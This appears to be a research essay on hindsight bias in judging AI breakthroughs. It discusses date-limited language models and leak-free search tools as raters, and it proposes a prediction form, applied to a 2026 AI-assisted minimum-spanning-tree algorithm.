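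The wording of summaries written today can also give away the outcome, and this is hard to screen for. Fettach and De Bie (2026), in *BAIT*, had two trained annotators look for nine kinds of biasing language in 50 news articles. The annotators agreed fairly well on which articles made past events seem predictable (0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but poorly on which words did so (an overlap of 0.33 out of 1, the lowest of the nine kinds). Across all nine kinds, the best language model did less than half as well at finding the passages as the annotators did when compared with each other. Giving raters the original documents with only the names changed would be safer.

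### Language models with a cutoff date

A language model trained only on text written up to the end of October 2012 would have no information about later outcomes. It could also rate thousands of results, more than human raters could manage.

In the closest test so far, by Li and Jacobson, GPT-4o predicted with modest success how often researchers would cite papers newer than its training data. Today's leading models were all trained on text describing AlexNet's success, so they can be tested fairly only on much newer results. To test predictions about 2012, researchers would have to train a model from scratch on text written before that success.

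Later knowledge could still get into the model's training data. A web page dated 2011 may include corrections from 2016. Developers also usually train a model on example answers before it can respond usefully to questions, and the people who write those examples today know how AI developed. Removing every doubtful document would leave less training text, and a model trained on too little might make poor judgements on any subject.

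Asking a model about certain names would reveal careless mistakes in filtering its training data. "AlexNet" and "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" both came into use after October 2012, so a model that can identify either was probably trained on later text. A stricter test would be to ask for the results of sports matches played in 2013. A model that predicts them clearly better than the bookmakers' odds was probably trained on the scores. Passing both tests would not prove that the training data contained no later text, but failing either should disqualify the model.

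The tools around a model can also leak later information. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System*, studied search systems that use a memory of earlier searches to rank documents. They kept the documents fixed and replayed a series of searches, first letting the system use only the searches that came before each query, and then letting it also use those that came afterwards.

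Access to later searches raised the share of relevant documents that the system found in its top 100 results by between 2.62 and 5.24 percentage points, and the increase was statistically clear in all 12 comparisons. A memory limited to earlier searches made the results worse than having no memory. Researchers who overlooked the leak of later searches into the memory would have underestimated that harm by between a third and a half.

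Suppose researchers give a model only documents from 2012, but its search tool has learned from what people looked for in the 2020s. The tool would put the AlexNet paper near the top because it later became famous, and the model would treat it as prominent. Zhou and colleagues propose recording when the system acquired each piece of information and rejecting any run that used even one item from after the cutoff. Their audit doesn't cover what a model learned in training, so the search tool could pass while the model still knew the outcome.

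A date-limited model that passed all these tests could be a useful additional rater, especially for choosing which forgotten results to compare with AlexNet. However, it would also have learned the opinions of its period. If most vision researchers in its training text doubted neural networks, its ratings would probably reflect that doubt. The ratings would then show what the literature suggested, but not what an unusually perceptive reader could have seen.

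### A form for results from 2026

If people write down a judgement at the time, they don't have to reconstruct it later. The LessWrong post *Hindsight Bias* argues that instructing juries to ignore an outcome doesn't help, so people have to record their predictions in advance.

The evidence for recording predictions is mixed. In *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, Rubin reports a 2026 study of 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. Those who had registered their plans before collecting data found their results just as expected as those who hadn't, with a correlation of −0.01. Writing a prediction down may not change how obvious the outcome later feels, but it preserves the prediction, which memory distorts. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of their own expectations shifted towards what had happened, although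 they rated the outcome as less foreseeable than they had beforehand.

A recent theorem is a suitable example. On 23 November 2026, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its number of steps grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers had looked for such an algorithm for decades. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically an OpenAI model called 6.2 Astra. The three researchers checked, simplified and clarified the work.

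The form below gives a judgement of that result as of 5 December 2026. The probabilities are rough opinions.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Why does the result look striking? | A model supplied the main ideas for a problem that specialists had failed to solve for decades |
| How might it come to little? | Models may be good at ideas that a proof can check, but much worse at ideas that need experiments. Or the solution may have needed only known techniques that nobody had combined |
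| How likely is the trend to matter? | 60% that by the end of 2029 two leading AI companies will have publicly credited an AI system with the main idea behind a training method they use |
| How likely is this result to become a milestone? | 3% that by the end of 2031 at least two of five general histories of AI, chosen by a rule fixed now, will call it a turning point |
| Who should respond? | Institutes that test AI models for dangerous abilities |
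| How? | One researcher spends two weeks finding out what the model contributed, then recommends whether to test models for original ideas in AI research |
| By when? | 31 March 2027 |
| What would show that they responded? | A dated memo, public or private, including one that gives reasons for doing nothing more |
| What would be too much to ask? | Changing an institute's whole research programme because of this paper |

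The form has separate entries for the trend and the paper because people arguing about AlexNet often confuse the two. AI systems may well transform research while this algorithm stays unknown outside computer science. A critic in 2036 could then fairly blame an institute for ignoring the trend, but would need a better reason to blame it for overlooking this paper.

The 3% figure is low partly because of competition from other results. In a blog post of 25 November 2026, Aaronson wrote that he had almost forgotten another AI-assisted theorem, Yupan Liu's proof that QIP(2) = PSPACE, within days of its appearance. He said it would have been a top result of 2025. The theorem describes which problems a computer can check by exchanging two quantum messages with a powerful but untrusted partner. This is close to Aaronson's own subject, so he was more likely than almost anyone to remember it.

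This is only one person's remark, but it suggests that silence can be less informative when many results compete for attention. Ten people who each have a one in five chance of writing about a result will all stay silent about 11% of the time. If competing results reduce each person's chance to one in 50, that rises to about 82%. A historian should therefore read less into silence about a theorem from November 2026 than into silence about AlexNet, which had fewer rivals for attention. Aaronson's post also shows how easily a search for responses can miss people, since there would be no sign that he had noticed the theorem if he had forgotten it completely.

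People should fill in the form soon after a result appears, because Roese and Vohs report that hindsight bias grows with time. They should also choose the results by a fixed rule, such as every AI result that two specialist blogs discuss in the same week, and include some that look routine. If they record only the results that excite them, they won't learn how many important ones they overlooked.

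One entry can't show whether a judge's estimates were accurate, because a result given a 3% chance of becoming a milestone sometimes becomes one. Even with 30 entries at 3%, there is a 40% chance (0.97^30) that none of the results becomes a milestone, if they are independent. With 300 entries, about nine should become milestones. If 30 do, the judge was underestimating new results, and critics can show this without relying on anyone's memory.
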